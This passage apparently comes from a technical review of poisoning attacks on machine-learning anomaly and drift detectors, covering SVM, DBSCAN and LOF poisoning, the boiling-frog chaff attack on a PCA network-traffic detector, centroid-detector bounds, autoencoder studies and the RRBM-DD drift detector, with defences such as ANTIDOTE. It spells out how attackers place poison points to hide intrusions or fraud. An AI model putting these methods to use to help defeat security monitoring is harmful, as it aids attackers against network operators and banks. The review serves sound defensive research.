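where ξᵢ measures how far point i lies on the wrong side of the plane and is 0 for accepted points. When ν is small, each excluded point is expensive, so the boundary stretches to take in nearly everything. The setting is also an upper limit on the share of training points that the detector excludes. At the same time, it is a lower limit on the share of support vectors, the points on or outside the boundary that alone determine its position. With ν at 0.02 and 700 training points, the detector excludes at most 14 points, and at least 14 points hold the boundary in place.

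The attacker can exploit this upper limit. Suppose his anomaly is among the 14 excluded points and nine of the others lie farther out. If he adds five poison points that also lie farther out, those 14 points fill the limit, and the boundary has to move to include the anomaly. Bhargava uses this argument to estimate the number of poison points needed as νn minus the number of normal points already farther out than the anomaly.

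An attacker with perfect knowledge can do better by optimising the position of each poison point. He starts the point at the anomaly's position and calculates how a small move would change the anomaly's score once the detector retrains. He moves the point in the direction that raises the score most and repeats this until the score stops rising. If the score is still negative, he adds another point.

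With the Gaussian kernel, the optimised attack needed 4 poison points on average and the simpler one needed 6.3. The averages were 3.4 and 9.9 with a linear kernel, and 8.7 and 9.4 with a polynomial kernel. Across the three kernels, the optimised attack needed an average of 0.76% of the training data. With the Gaussian kernel, every anomaly evaded the detector at an average poison share of 1.14%, or eight points, with a range from 0.42% to 4.2%.

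In a poster on the same work, *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Bhargava and Clifton (2019) state that the attacker needs to control only 0.01% of the training set. This is almost certainly a fraction of 0.01, or 1%, misprinted as a percentage. In a training set of 700 points, 0.01% is less than a tenth of one point, while 1% is seven points, which fits the dissertation's results.

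A larger ν forces the attacker to add more points, and Bhargava found that attack size did grow with ν. But a larger ν also makes the detector less accurate. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 lets the detector exclude 35 training points instead of 14, and nearly all of the extra points would be normal.

### Too few points to shift an average

An attack this small would be hard to detect as concept drift in the usual sense. Suppose all four poison points lie six standard deviations from the mean of some feature, in the same direction. They make up 0.57% of the data, so they shift the mean by 0.034 standard deviations. The mean of 700 points varies by about 0.038 standard deviations by chance, so a drift detector that monitors averages would almost certainly miss the shift. The attack on DBSCAN would be much easier to detect this way. Its 42 points, at only three standard deviations, would shift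 the mean by 0.17 standard deviations, more than four times the chance variation.

The false positive rate is not very informative either. With the Gaussian kernel, it fell slightly on seven of the nine anomaly types and stayed the same on nmap. The dissertation reports that it rose from 1% to 5% on CICIDS2017, but this contradicts the general finding, and the 5% may be a misprint for 0.5%.

Bhargava compared the optimised attack with an older one, by Battista Biggio and colleagues, designed to maximise an SVM's errors. The optimised attack always hid the chosen anomaly, while the older attack hid it in only 56% of cases despite usually using more poison. An indiscriminate attack is evidently poor at hiding one particular point.

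### Two ensembles

One existing defence, reject on negative impact (RONI), removes training points that reduce the model's accuracy. Bhargava rejects it here because these poison points usually lower the false positive rate, so they look helpful by that test.

A more promising idea is to train several detectors on different samples of the data and combine their votes, in the hope that some samples contain little poison. Bhargava first tried ordinary bagging, training each of ten SVMs on a random sample drawn with replacement. The samples were between 80% and 95% of the original size, and depending on that size, the method caught between 16% and 26% of the hidden anomalies on average. Bhargava explains that there were too few poison points for the sampling to exclude them. A more exact explanation may be that uniform sampling removes normal and poison points at the same rate, so the poison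 share stays the same on average.

Bhargava's own version samples unevenly. The optimised attack places its points close to the boundary, so the defender wants fewer points from there:

1. He trains an SVM on the poisoned data and calculates the score g(x) of every point.
2. He ranks the points by the absolute value of the score and puts the 15 closest to the boundary in one group and the rest in another.
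3. For each of ten new SVMs, he draws a sample 70% as large as the group near the boundary and another 99% as large as the remaining group.
4. He combines the ten verdicts by averaging their votes.

The table below gives the results for the Gaussian kernel. Bhargava did not test either ensemble with the linear or polynomial kernel. The figures for ordinary bagging cover all four sample sizes.

| Anomaly type | Detected by bagging | Detected by uneven sampling | False positive rate before the attack | False positive rate with uneven sampling |
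|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD: back | 0–10% | 90% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| KDD: neptune | 10–20% | 90% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| KDD: teardrop | 20–40% | 80% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| KDD: nmap | 0–20% | 70% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| KDD: ipsweep | 10–20% | 90% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Yahoo S5 | 10–30% | 60% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Thyroid | 20–70% | 70% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Credit card | 20–30% | 90% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| CICIDS2017 | 10% | 60% | 1.0% | 5.6% |

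Uneven sampling caught 78% of the anomalies, three times as many as bagging at its best. It also raised the false positive rate on every dataset, from an average of 1.3% to 3.2%, or from about 9 to 22 in every 700 normal points. Bhargava gives no false positive rate for ordinary bagging, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from using an ensemble and how much from the uneven sampling.

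The uneven sampling probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy. If four of the 15 points nearest the boundary are poison, the other 11 are normal, and the defender thins them out just as much. Those normal points help hold the boundary in place, so when some are missing it tends to shrink, leaving other normal points outside. On clean data all 15 would be normal, so the loss should remain when nobody is attacking. Bhargava measured it only on poisoned data.

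The detection rates are also likely to be optimistic. Bhargava chose the 70% so that each sample would leave out about four points near the boundary, which was the average size of the attack, but a real defender wouldn't know that number. The experiment also covered only the optimised attack. The simpler attack places its points farther out than the anomaly, where they may not be among the 15 nearest the boundary. It needs about two more points than the optimised attack, which seems a small addition if it avoids the defence.

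### Trying one detector's poison on another

An operator might instead run a second detector as a check and hope that poison made for one does not work on the other. To test this, Bhargava trained each detector on the data poisoned for each of the others and counted how many of the ten anomalies of each type it accepted. The share of anomalies that evaded the second detector, averaged over the nine types, was as follows.

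| Poison made for | Evaded DBSCAN | Evaded LOF | Evaded one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | – | 84% | 9% |
| LOF | 4% | – | 21% |
| One-class SVM | 8% | 43% | – |

The attack on DBSCAN usually works on LOF because it adds more points than the 20 neighbours that LOF considers, so the anomaly ends up among points of similar density. Other attacks also transferred in some cases, although Bhargava concludes that this is the only one that does. Poison made for the SVM hid 43% of the anomalies from LOF, including all ten on CICIDS2017. One possible reason is that each optimised point starts at the anomaly's position and may stay near it, which would raise the local density. Poison made for LOF hid nine of the ten credit card frauds from the SVM.

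LOF is therefore a poor check on either DBSCAN or the SVM. Those two make a better pair, since the second detector missed less than 10% of the anomalies, whichever of the two came second. For these reasons, Bhargava recommends combining different kinds of detector.

This protects well against an attacker who doesn't know about the second detector. But the attacker in these experiments always knows the operator's system, so he would target both detectors. If the two sets of poison points don't interfere, he needs about 42 for DBSCAN and 4 for the SVM, or 46 in all, which is only about a tenth more than for DBSCAN alone.

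The check also produces false alarms when there is no attack. Before any attack, DBSCAN wrongly flagged 2.0% of normal points on average and the SVM 1.3%. Investigating every point that either detector flags would therefore give a false-positive rate of up to 3.3%, depending on how many points both flag. That is about the same as the rates Bhargava measured with the defences in place, 3.5% for DBSCAN and 3.2% for the SVM. Treating every disagreement between the detectors as a poisoning alarm would also work badly, because they already disagree about some normal points on clean data.

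### How much evidence there is for the loss of accuracy

Bhargava's claim that detecting the attacks degrades the detector has reasonable support for DBSCAN and the one-class SVM. The false positive rate was higher than before the attack in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Random variation could explain many of the individual increases, but it is unlikely to explain why nearly all the rates rose. For LOF, the claim is plausible given how the defence works, but there are no measurements to support it.

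The dissertation's claim that the defences caught 83% of attacks is harder to accept. Its tables show 72% for LOF and 78% for the SVM. If 83% is the unweighted average across the three detectors, perturbing the points must have exposed 99% of the anomalies hidden from DBSCAN. A rate that high is possible if the perturbations were fitted to anomalies the experimenter already knew about, as they seem to have been.

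Like the DBSCAN defence, the defences for LOF and the SVM disturb a single dataset and look for verdicts that change easily. Verdicts on normal points at the edge of the data also change easily. The experiments therefore measured the accuracy lost by testing for such verdicts, and an alarm that monitors a stream for change could affect accuracy quite differently.

Few other researchers have produced comparable figures. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that, for detectors in industrial plants, corrupted training data has been studied directly much less than evasion. The studies it cites on those detectors focus on models that keep learning while in service. An attacker can spread the poison over many rounds of retraining in that setting, whereas Bhargava's attacker adds all his points to a fixed training set.

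## Slow poisoning of network-traffic detectors

Retraining a detector every week gives an attacker a weekly chance to poison it. The attacker can start with poison so weak that the detector accepts nearly all of it. Retraining on that poison makes the detector slightly more tolerant, so the attacker can send slightly more the next week. Nelson (2010) calls this a boiling-frog attack in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, after the folk tale about boiling a frog by heating the water slowly. Each week's change is small, so a drift detector's chance of detecting the attack depends on its reference window.

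### Rolling and fixed reference windows

Suppose an attack moves the mean of some traffic measurement by 0.1 a week, and a poisoning alarm sounds when the mean differs from a reference mean by more than 0.5. If the reference is last week's mean, the difference is always 0.1 and the alarm never sounds, even though the mean has moved by 5.2 after a year. If the reference stays fixed at the mean from before the attack, the alarm sounds in week 6, when the difference reaches 0.6.

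But legitimate traffic that grows by 0.1 a week produces the same numbers, so it also sets off the alarm in week 6. If the operator investigates, finds nothing wrong and makes the current week the new reference, the next false alarm comes six weeks later. Resetting the reference each time leads to eight or nine false alarms a year. If the operator keeps the old reference, the alarm goes off every week from then on.

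Lowering the threshold doesn't fix the problem with the rolling reference. Suppose the weekly mean also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two weeks then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so even without drift, the mean would rise by more than 0.1 in about a quarter of weeks.

The operator could instead compare each week with the data from k weeks earlier. An attack that moves the mean by 0.1 a week then sets off the alarm if k is at least 6. With k at 12, though, an attacker who moves the mean by only 0.04 a week keeps the difference at 0.48 and never sets off the alarm. A longer lag exposes slower attacks, but it also causes false alarms when legitimate growth is slower. An attacker can use any rate of drift that the operator tolerates, even if he controls only a few of the many computers that jointly train a detector.

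### Hiding a flood of traffic

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a detector for unusual network traffic and developed a defence, also called ANTIDOTE. Nelson's dissertation describes this work in detail, including the tests of the boiling-frog attack.

The data came from Abilene, a backbone network in the United States, and covered six months of 2004. Abilene had 12 hubs and therefore 144 flows, where a flow is all the traffic with the same entry and exit hubs. The operator wants to detect when one flow suddenly grows, but can measure only the total traffic on each link, every five minutes. The usual concern is a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a victim with traffic.

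The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions (four for Abilene) describe most of the variation. The detector splits each measurement into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, and flags the measurement if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

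Suppose there are only two links, and their traffic always rises and falls by the same amount. The main direction is then the diagonal, at 45 degrees to each axis. A flood that adds 10 units to the first link alone leaves a remainder of 10 × sin 45°, or 7.1. If the attacker sends irregular bursts along the first link during the training week, the data vary more along that link's axis, and the main direction tilts towards it. If the angle between the main direction and that axis falls to 20 degrees, the same flood leaves a remainder of only 3.4, which may be under the threshold.

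Nelson calls the added junk traffic chaff. The attacker sends it along the flow that he later wants to flood, and he can't delay or remove anyone else's traffic. Since he wants to add variance, he sends most when the link is already busy. At a time when the link carries traffic x, he adds

(x − a)^θ if x is greater than a, and nothing otherwise,

where a is typically the mean traffic and θ sets the strength of the attack.

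Nelson measured the effect of a single poisoned week by training the detector on one week of traffic and simulating a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 five-minute periods of the following week. Without poison, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38% with the same amount of chaff. Nobody has that knowledge in practice, so 28% is the more relevant figure.

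### Three weeks instead of one

In the boiling-frog attack, the operator retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding every period that the current detector flags. The attacker increases the chaff each week. Nelson tested schedules in which traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week.

At 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% of the floods after three weeks. At 5% a week, it missed 50% after three weeks, and at 2%, more than 50% after ten. Discarding the flagged periods did little to stop this. It removed only about 5% of the chaff on the three slower schedules. It removed more on the fastest schedule at first, but within a month the poison had corrupted the detector so much that the share fell to about 5% there too.

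Nelson contrasts the 5% schedule with a single-week attack, which must raise traffic by about 18% at once to make the detector miss half the floods. But growth of 5% a week adds up to 16% after three weeks. The slow attacker therefore seems to need nearly as much extra traffic in total, and the advantage is mainly that traffic never jumps in a single week. If so, comparing average link traffic with a fixed reference, with an alarm at 10%, would catch the 5% schedule in the second week and the 1% schedule in the tenth. It would also raise a false alarm in the tenth week on a network whose legitimate traffic grew by 1% a week.

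The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because its traffic had no long-term drift. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over the six months that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poison. Nelson therefore simulated traffic with daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless spikes, but no lasting change. The detector failed even under these ideal conditions, which is good evidence that the attack works. The simulation is much less useful for judging a defence, which in practice would also have to handle harmless long-term changes in traffic.

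### ANTIDOTE and its cost without poison

ANTIDOTE replaces the detector's statistics with ones that a minority of extreme points can hardly change. It does not raise an alarm when the data drift.

PCA measures spread by the variance, which squares each deviation from the mean, so a few bursts of chaff have a large effect on it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the points from their median. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 2 to 20, the standard deviation rises to 9.2, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. The attacker would have to control half the data to make the median absolute deviation arbitrarily large.

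There is no quick formula for the direction with the largest median absolute deviation, so ANTIDOTE tries many angles and refines the best one. It repeats this search for each further direction. It also sets the threshold from the median and the median absolute deviation of the remainders.

The original threshold assumes that the remainders roughly follow a normal distribution. When Nelson combined it with the robust directions, it was far too low and would have flagged too much normal traffic. Making only the directions robust could therefore have greatly reduced accuracy on clean data. ANTIDOTE's new threshold instead assumes a Laplace distribution, in which large values are more common.

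Both changes together reduced accuracy only slightly on clean data. Nelson compared the detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal point. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Without poison, ANTIDOTE's average AUC was slightly lower than the PCA detector's. With 5% chaff, ANTIDOTE was already better. Above 20%, the PCA detector came close to guessing, while ANTIDOTE's AUC fell relatively little.

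ANTIDOTE also missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector at any given level of chaff. When the boiling-frog attack increased the chaff by 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. At 5% and 15% a week, the share of missed floods peaked after a few weeks, then fell as ANTIDOTE flagged more of the growing chaff and the operator discarded it before retraining.

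These results are the best evidence so far that a detector can be made robust without losing much accuracy. The comparison on clean data somewhat favored the PCA detector, because Nelson chose two weeks on which it did particularly well. Even without poisoning, the PCA detector was weak on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where a flood left only a small remainder. ANTIDOTE largely removed both weaknesses.

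The loss of accuracy could still be greater in real use. Nobody had labelled the Abilene traffic, so Nelson treated a measurement as normal if it lay close to a smoothed forecast, leaving out the most unusual 1% of each flow. Honest but unusual traffic would probably cause most false positives. In the boiling-frog experiment, ANTIDOTE discarded about 9% of the chaff on the slowest schedules, compared with 5% for the PCA detector. When chaff is only a small part of the traffic, a detector that discards more of it probably discards more honest traffic too.

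Nelson's attacks were also designed for the PCA detector. The attacker who knew all the traffic did best against PCA but worst against ANTIDOTE, presumably because he had optimised his chaff for PCA. Nelson does not establish what an attack designed for ANTIDOTE could do.

### How far can an attacker drag the centre?

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, by Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov, proves limits that hold for every attack of a certain kind, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that someone thought to try. Their detector, like the bank-card detector, flags any point more than a fixed radius r from a running mean and learns only from the points it accepts. The attacker's best move is always to place each point exactly r from the current mean, in the direction of the anomaly, as the card thief does.

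Let D be the distance that he has dragged the mean, measured in radii, after adding i points to a detector that started with n. If the detector keeps all its past data, then

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If it keeps only n points and each new point replaces an average old one, then

D = i/n.

With n = 1,000, moving the mean by three radii takes about 19,000 poison points in the first case but only 3,000 in the second. Keeping all the data gives old points more and more weight, which protects the detector but also stops it from adapting to legitimate change. This resembles the choice between a fixed and a rolling reference, but it concerns the detector's own training data.

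Kloft and Laskov found that replacing the old point nearest to the new one slows the attack when the data have few features, but not when they have many. The rule is meant to work because a new poison point would often replace an earlier one. On real web traffic, an attacker who controlled every new point had to overwrite at most 35% of a 250-point training set to hide any of 20 attacks.

All this assumes that no honest traffic arrives during the attack. Suppose instead that a share ν of the new points is poison. On average, each new point then moves the mean forward by ν/n radii because of the attacker, while honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

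D = ν / (1 − ν),

and the expected displacement never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. A poison share of 5% can move the mean by 0.053 radii, 10% by 0.11 and 20% by 0.25. With n at 1,000 and a share of 10%, the mean covers half the possible distance in about 770 points, and after that patience gains the attacker less and less.

The limit applies when the attacker's share of the data is fixed, so it does not contradict the success of the boiling-frog attack, in which Nelson's attacker sent more chaff every week. It also assumes that honest traffic stays centred on its original mean. If honest traffic drifts, the detector follows it, and the limit does not cover how far the drift and the attack together can move the mean.

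### Halting the updates

The limit so far counts every honest point as accepted. In reality, dragging the mean away pushes some honest points outside the radius. The detector then stops learning from them, so the poison makes up a larger share of what it does learn, and the attack can speed up. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. The expected displacement is then at most

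(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

They tested the idea on 2,950 legitimate web requests and 69 attacks of 20 types. For each type, they calculated the smallest poison share that could hide it, ignoring the effect of false positives. These shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. The attack that required the largest share exploits a flaw in a Microsoft web server and lies 0.179 radii outside the boundary. In a simulation with α at 0.5%, this attack failed with a poison share of 14% and succeeded with 16%.

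The formula's guarantee weakens as α, the tolerated false-positive rate, rises, so it is strongest for detectors that produce very few false positives. For the same attack, an α of 0.5% rules out any attacker with less than about 14.8% of the traffic. An α of 2.5% rules out only those with less than 13%, and an α of 10% only those with less than 5.8%.

A strict limit can, however, cause false alarms. In one experiment, Kloft and Laskov measured the false positive rate on 500 held-out requests, where the normal rate was 0.1%. At that rate, about 1.4% of such samples would contain three or more false positives by chance, enough to exceed a 0.5% limit. An operator who checked a fresh sample every day would mistakenly halt updates about five times a year. This would almost never happen with 50,000 requests per check. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting data for up to 24 hours before each update.

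More data would not prevent false alarms caused by honest drift. If the operator measures false positives on old requests that he knows are honest, those requests will fall outside the radius as traffic changes and the detector follows it, and the updates will stop. If he uses new requests, somebody has to find out which of the flagged ones were honest. Kloft and Laskov drew all their honest requests at random from the same collection, so their experiments had no drift of this kind.

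The rule also depends on whether the region a detector accepts as normal can grow. The 2012 journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* keeps the radius fixed, partly because an attacker could otherwise poison the radius as well. A region of fixed size can't cover new points without excluding some of the area it used to cover, so the attack produces false positives. DBSCAN's clusters can grow, and Bhargava's attacks usually lowered its false positive rate, so a limit on false positives would not have stopped them.

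### An autoencoder that retrains on its own verdicts

Later researchers tested neural networks in place of means and principal components. Madani and Vlajic (2018) used an autoencoder in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. After training on normal traffic, it reconstructs normal traffic well but attack traffic poorly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. An autoencoder with linear layers learns the same directions as PCA, while a nonlinear one can also learn curved patterns.

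The slides *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (2018) describe a small network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one of 10. It was trained on 812,814 normal records and tested on 47,911 normal records and 29,378 attacks. The slides call the dataset NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the old KDD Cup '99 collection. NSL-KDD usually has only about 150,000 records, so these probably came from the larger original with duplicates removed.

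Madani (2021), in *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence*, explains how the simulated retraining works:

1. The operator trains the detector on clean, normal records.
2. A new batch arrives that contains both attacks and normal records, and the normal ones have drifted away from the original data.
3. The detector classifies the batch, and the operator adds the records that look sufficiently normal to the training set.
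4. He retrains the detector and repeats the process until there are no attacks left to add.

Any attack the detector misses in the third step becomes a poison point, and any normal record it wrongly flags is left out of training. Without those records, the detector could fail to adapt when legitimate traffic changes. Both kinds of error can therefore build up over time. This simulation is more realistic than Nelson's in one respect, since it includes drift in legitimate traffic.

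Madani and Vlajic report that the autoencoder's detection accuracy was more than 15% better than a PCA detector's. Its performance was also more stable under contamination, and the poison share of its training data stayed just below 2%. That share depended on how many attacks the detector let through, not on a level the experimenters set.

The 2% is less impressive than it sounds if this test used the data described in the slides. Even if the detector had missed all 29,378 attacks, they would have made up only about 3.5% of the enlarged training set, because the 812,814 clean records stay in it. An operator who discards old records to keep up with drift would not have as many clean records to dilute the attacks.

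The poison also consisted of ordinary attack records, which were neither designed to move the detector nor introduced in order of increasing strength. A boiling-frog attacker would choose records whose reconstruction error lies just under the threshold. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a detector trains on its own errors, which is a common problem, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who poisons the detector gradually.

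### Deep detectors with more contamination

*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) tested six deep detectors with more poison, mixing attack records into normal training data at ratios of 5%, 8% and 12%. Each test was repeated 20 times. The table gives the average F1 score, in percent, on NSL-KDD and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a newer dataset that simulates a complex network.

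| Detector | NSL-KDD, clean | NSL-KDD, 5% | NSL-KDD, 12% | IDS2018, clean | IDS2018, 5% | IDS2018, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 94.1 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 42.0 |
| DUAD | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 67.5 | 56.5 | 43.7 |
| ALAD | 89.4 | 88.2 | 83.7 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 35.0 |
| DAGMM | 86.0 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 41.7 | 30.4 | 15.9 |
| DSEBM | 93.4 | 89.5 | 78.5 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 31.8 |
| NeuTraLAD | 94.4 | 90.5 | 82.1 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 24.8 |

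At 5% contamination, the autoencoder lost 10 points on both datasets, which suggests that Madani and Vlajic's result is fragile. DSEBM, which assigns each record an energy and flags those with high energy, lost almost nothing on the newer dataset. But it performed so badly on that dataset with clean data that its stability is of little use.

These scores are probably optimistic because Nkashama and colleagues used labels from a fifth of the test data to choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which an operator without labels can't do. They also poisoned a fixed training set once, with ordinary attacks, so the test doesn't cover slow poisoning. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* studies neural detectors that keep training while they monitor industrial plants. It reports no known earlier study of poisoning such detectors on data from many sensors over time.

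The most useful comparison for judging whether robustness reduces performance is between the autoencoder and DUAD, an autoencoder with a filter. During training, DUAD repeatedly clusters the data and keeps only the low-variance clusters, on the assumption that anomalies vary more than normal traffic. On NSL-KDD, DUAD scored 2.4 points lower than the autoencoder on clean data but 10.4 points higher with 12% contamination. On the original KDD data, DUAD scored higher both on clean data (96.6 against 93.8) and with 12% contamination (88.0 against 69.9).

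On the newer dataset, DUAD also had the higher F1 score on clean data. It caught 74% of the attacks, compared with 58% for the plain autoencoder, but 38% of the records it flagged were normal, compared with about 31% for the autoencoder. These figures imply that an operator would see roughly 1.8 times as many false positives with DUAD. Part of this difference may come from the threshold, since the one with the best F1 score need not give both detectors the same false positive rate. With 12% contamination, DUAD's lead on this dataset shrank from 4.5 points to 1.7, so the filter seems to help less where attacks are harder to tell apart from normal traffic.

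## A drift detector for data streams built to ignore false change

The defences described so far try to resist changes in the data or to expose them. But a model that keeps learning also has to adapt to some changes, such as a cardholder's move to a more expensive city. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, built a drift detector meant to respond to real drift and ignore drift injected by an attacker. This differs from raising a poisoning alarm, because a detector that works perfectly gives no signal of an attack, and the operator may never learn about it.

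The drift detector works alongside a classifier that learns from a data stream, where points arrive continuously and too fast to store. The drift detector needs labels for at least some points, so an operator couldn't use it unchanged with an anomaly detector that learns without labels.

Earlier work on streams used the term "adversarial drift" more narrowly. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses it for the change that attackers cause when they probe a deployed classifier and then craft inputs to evade it. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) pointed out that research on drift treated all changes alike, which left drift detectors open to attackers who try to evade them. They also described a trade-off in which a classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs is harder to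 evade, but the attacks that do get through closely resemble legitimate data, so a drift detector is less likely to detect them.

### How injected drift misleads a standard detector

When a standard drift detector issues a warning, the operator starts saving recent points and trains a new classifier on them in the background. The new classifier replaces the old one when the detector signals drift.

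Suppose the classifier has made errors on 5% of its first 1,000 payments and the operator uses DDM, the detector that tracks the error rate. An attacker now submits payments with false labels, so that the classifier gets every one wrong. DDM reaches the warning level after 7 of these payments and the drift level after 14. By then the operator has saved only eight payments, all from the attacker, and he replaces a classifier that was right 95% of the time with one trained only on those eight. When honest payments resume, the new classifier will get many of them wrong, so DDM will probably signal drift again and the operator will have to rebuild the classifier a second time.

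Other standard detectors use different statistics. EDDM monitors the distance between one error and the next, and WSTD compares recent results with older ones using a rank test. But they all signal when some difference exceeds a threshold. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that this makes them easy to fool, because they measure how much the data have changed without examining what the new points contain. Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025) note in *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation* that attacks and ordinary drift also have the same effect on the model, which no longer matches the data it receives.

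An attacker can also stop a classifier from adapting when it should. If a fraud ring starts using 90-euro gift cards, the classifier has to learn that these purchases are now suspicious. An attacker can inject contradictory evidence, in the form of gift-card purchases labelled as honest, so that the classifier adapts more slowly or, with enough poisoned data, not at all.

Injected drift can waste labelling effort too. Suppose a bank's analysts can check 1,000 payments a day, and the bank chooses the ones that look most unlike past data. If an attacker submits 250 strange payments, they could take up a quarter of those checks. Even if the analysts recognise all of them as fake, they will have had less time for the payments that would have helped the classifier.

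### Single poisoned points and whole poisoned concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk divide adversarial drift into two types. In an *instance-based* attack, the attacker injects separate corrupted points with flipped labels or altered features. This suits an attacker who doesn't yet know the data well, and the points are harder to trace if they come from several sources. An outlier filter may catch some of the points when there are few.

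In a *concept-based* attack, the poison points form a coherent group with its own distribution, as a real new pattern of behaviour would. The attacker must know the data well, but the attack evades outlier filters because each poison point has many similar neighbours. In a compact group of 250, for example, the 20 or so neighbours used to compute a point's local outlier factor would nearly all be poison too, so most of the group would look normal.

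According to Korycki and Krawczyk, concept-based attacks can both cause false drift signals and interfere with adaptation to real drift, while instance-based attacks only interfere with adaptation. The claim about instance-based attacks seems to hold only if the share of poisoned data is steady. Suppose an attacker suddenly starts flipping 5% of the labels in a stream with two classes. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% would then appear to be wrong 9.5% of the time, and DDM would signal drift after about 470 points, even though neither the classifier nor the honest data had changed.

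### Learning what the stream looks like

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector, RRBM-DD, is based on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with a visible layer that holds the features of a point and a hidden layer that learns patterns among them. They add a third layer for the point's class. Neurons connect only to neurons in neighbouring layers. Like an autoencoder, the network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly.

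Without its protections against poison, the detector works as follows:

1. The network reads a new point, including its label, and computes the hidden layer.
2. It reconstructs the features and the label from the hidden layer, and the detector measures the error.
3. The detector averages this error over a batch of 25 to 100 points, because a single odd point says little about drift.
4. It fits a straight line to the average errors of recent batches. The slope of the line is the trend.
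5. A statistical test, the Granger causality test, checks whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one. If it does not, the detector signals drift.
6. The network trains on the batch, so that it keeps up with the stream.

For a point with d features and Z possible classes, the reconstruction error is

R = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)² ),

where i runs over the features and k over the classes. Here xᵢ is a feature and x̃ᵢ its reconstruction, yₖ is 1 for the point's labelled class and 0 for the others, and ỹₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k.

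Suppose a payment has two features, 0.3 and 0.6, and the label "honest". The network reconstructs the features as 0.35 and 0.5 and gives "honest" a probability of 0.9. The error is √(0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.18. If an attacker flips the label and the reconstruction stays the same, the error rises to 1.28. So false labels can dominate the error when there are few features. With 5% of the labels flipped, the average error of a batch would rise from 0.18 to about 0.24, and with 25% flipped, to about 0.46.

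A steady share of poisoned data raises the error but does not keep it rising, which is one reason to track the error's slope. Suppose the average error has been 0.4 for five batches, so the slope is 0. If the error then jumps to 0.9 and stays there, the slope over the last five batches rises to 0.10, then 0.15, and returns to 0 once all five come from the new distribution.

The final test could cause false alarms. The standard Granger test assumes that one series does not help predict another unless there is evidence that it does. In a stable stream where the slope fluctuates only by chance, there may be nothing to predict, and the detector would then signal drift. Korycki and Krawczyk do not report its false-alarm rate on streams without drift.

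### Limiting the pull of poison points

RRBM-DD has two safeguards to keep the network from learning the poison as normal.

The first is a robust gradient, adapted from work by Holland and Ikeda. Training normally averages the influence of all the points in a batch. Suppose nine points each push a connection's weight up by 0.1 and one poison point pushes it down by 2. The average is −0.11, so the poison point reverses the direction of the update. A robust average limits how far one extreme value can pull the result.

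The printed formula for this step is puzzling, however. It multiplies the data's contribution to the weight update by a robust average of the classification loss, which is commonly 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error. If the network classified every point in a batch correctly, that average would be 0 and the data would contribute nothing to the update. The program presumably takes a robust average of the points' contributions instead.

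The other safeguard changes the network's energy function. This function gives every state of the network a number, and states with lower energy are more probable. Training lowers the energy of states that resemble the data. Korycki and Krawczyk add two terms:

½ Σᵢ gᵢ(vᵢ − ṽᵢ)² + ½ Σᵢ (ṽᵢ − b̃ᵢ)² / σ̃ᵢ².

Here vᵢ is the value of a visible neuron, and ṽᵢ is its counterpart in a model of the noise, with mean b̃ᵢ and variance σ̃ᵢ². The gate gᵢ is 1 or 0. When the network classifies a feature as corrupted by poison, it sets the gate to 0 and attributes the value to noise, which should keep the feature from influencing training.

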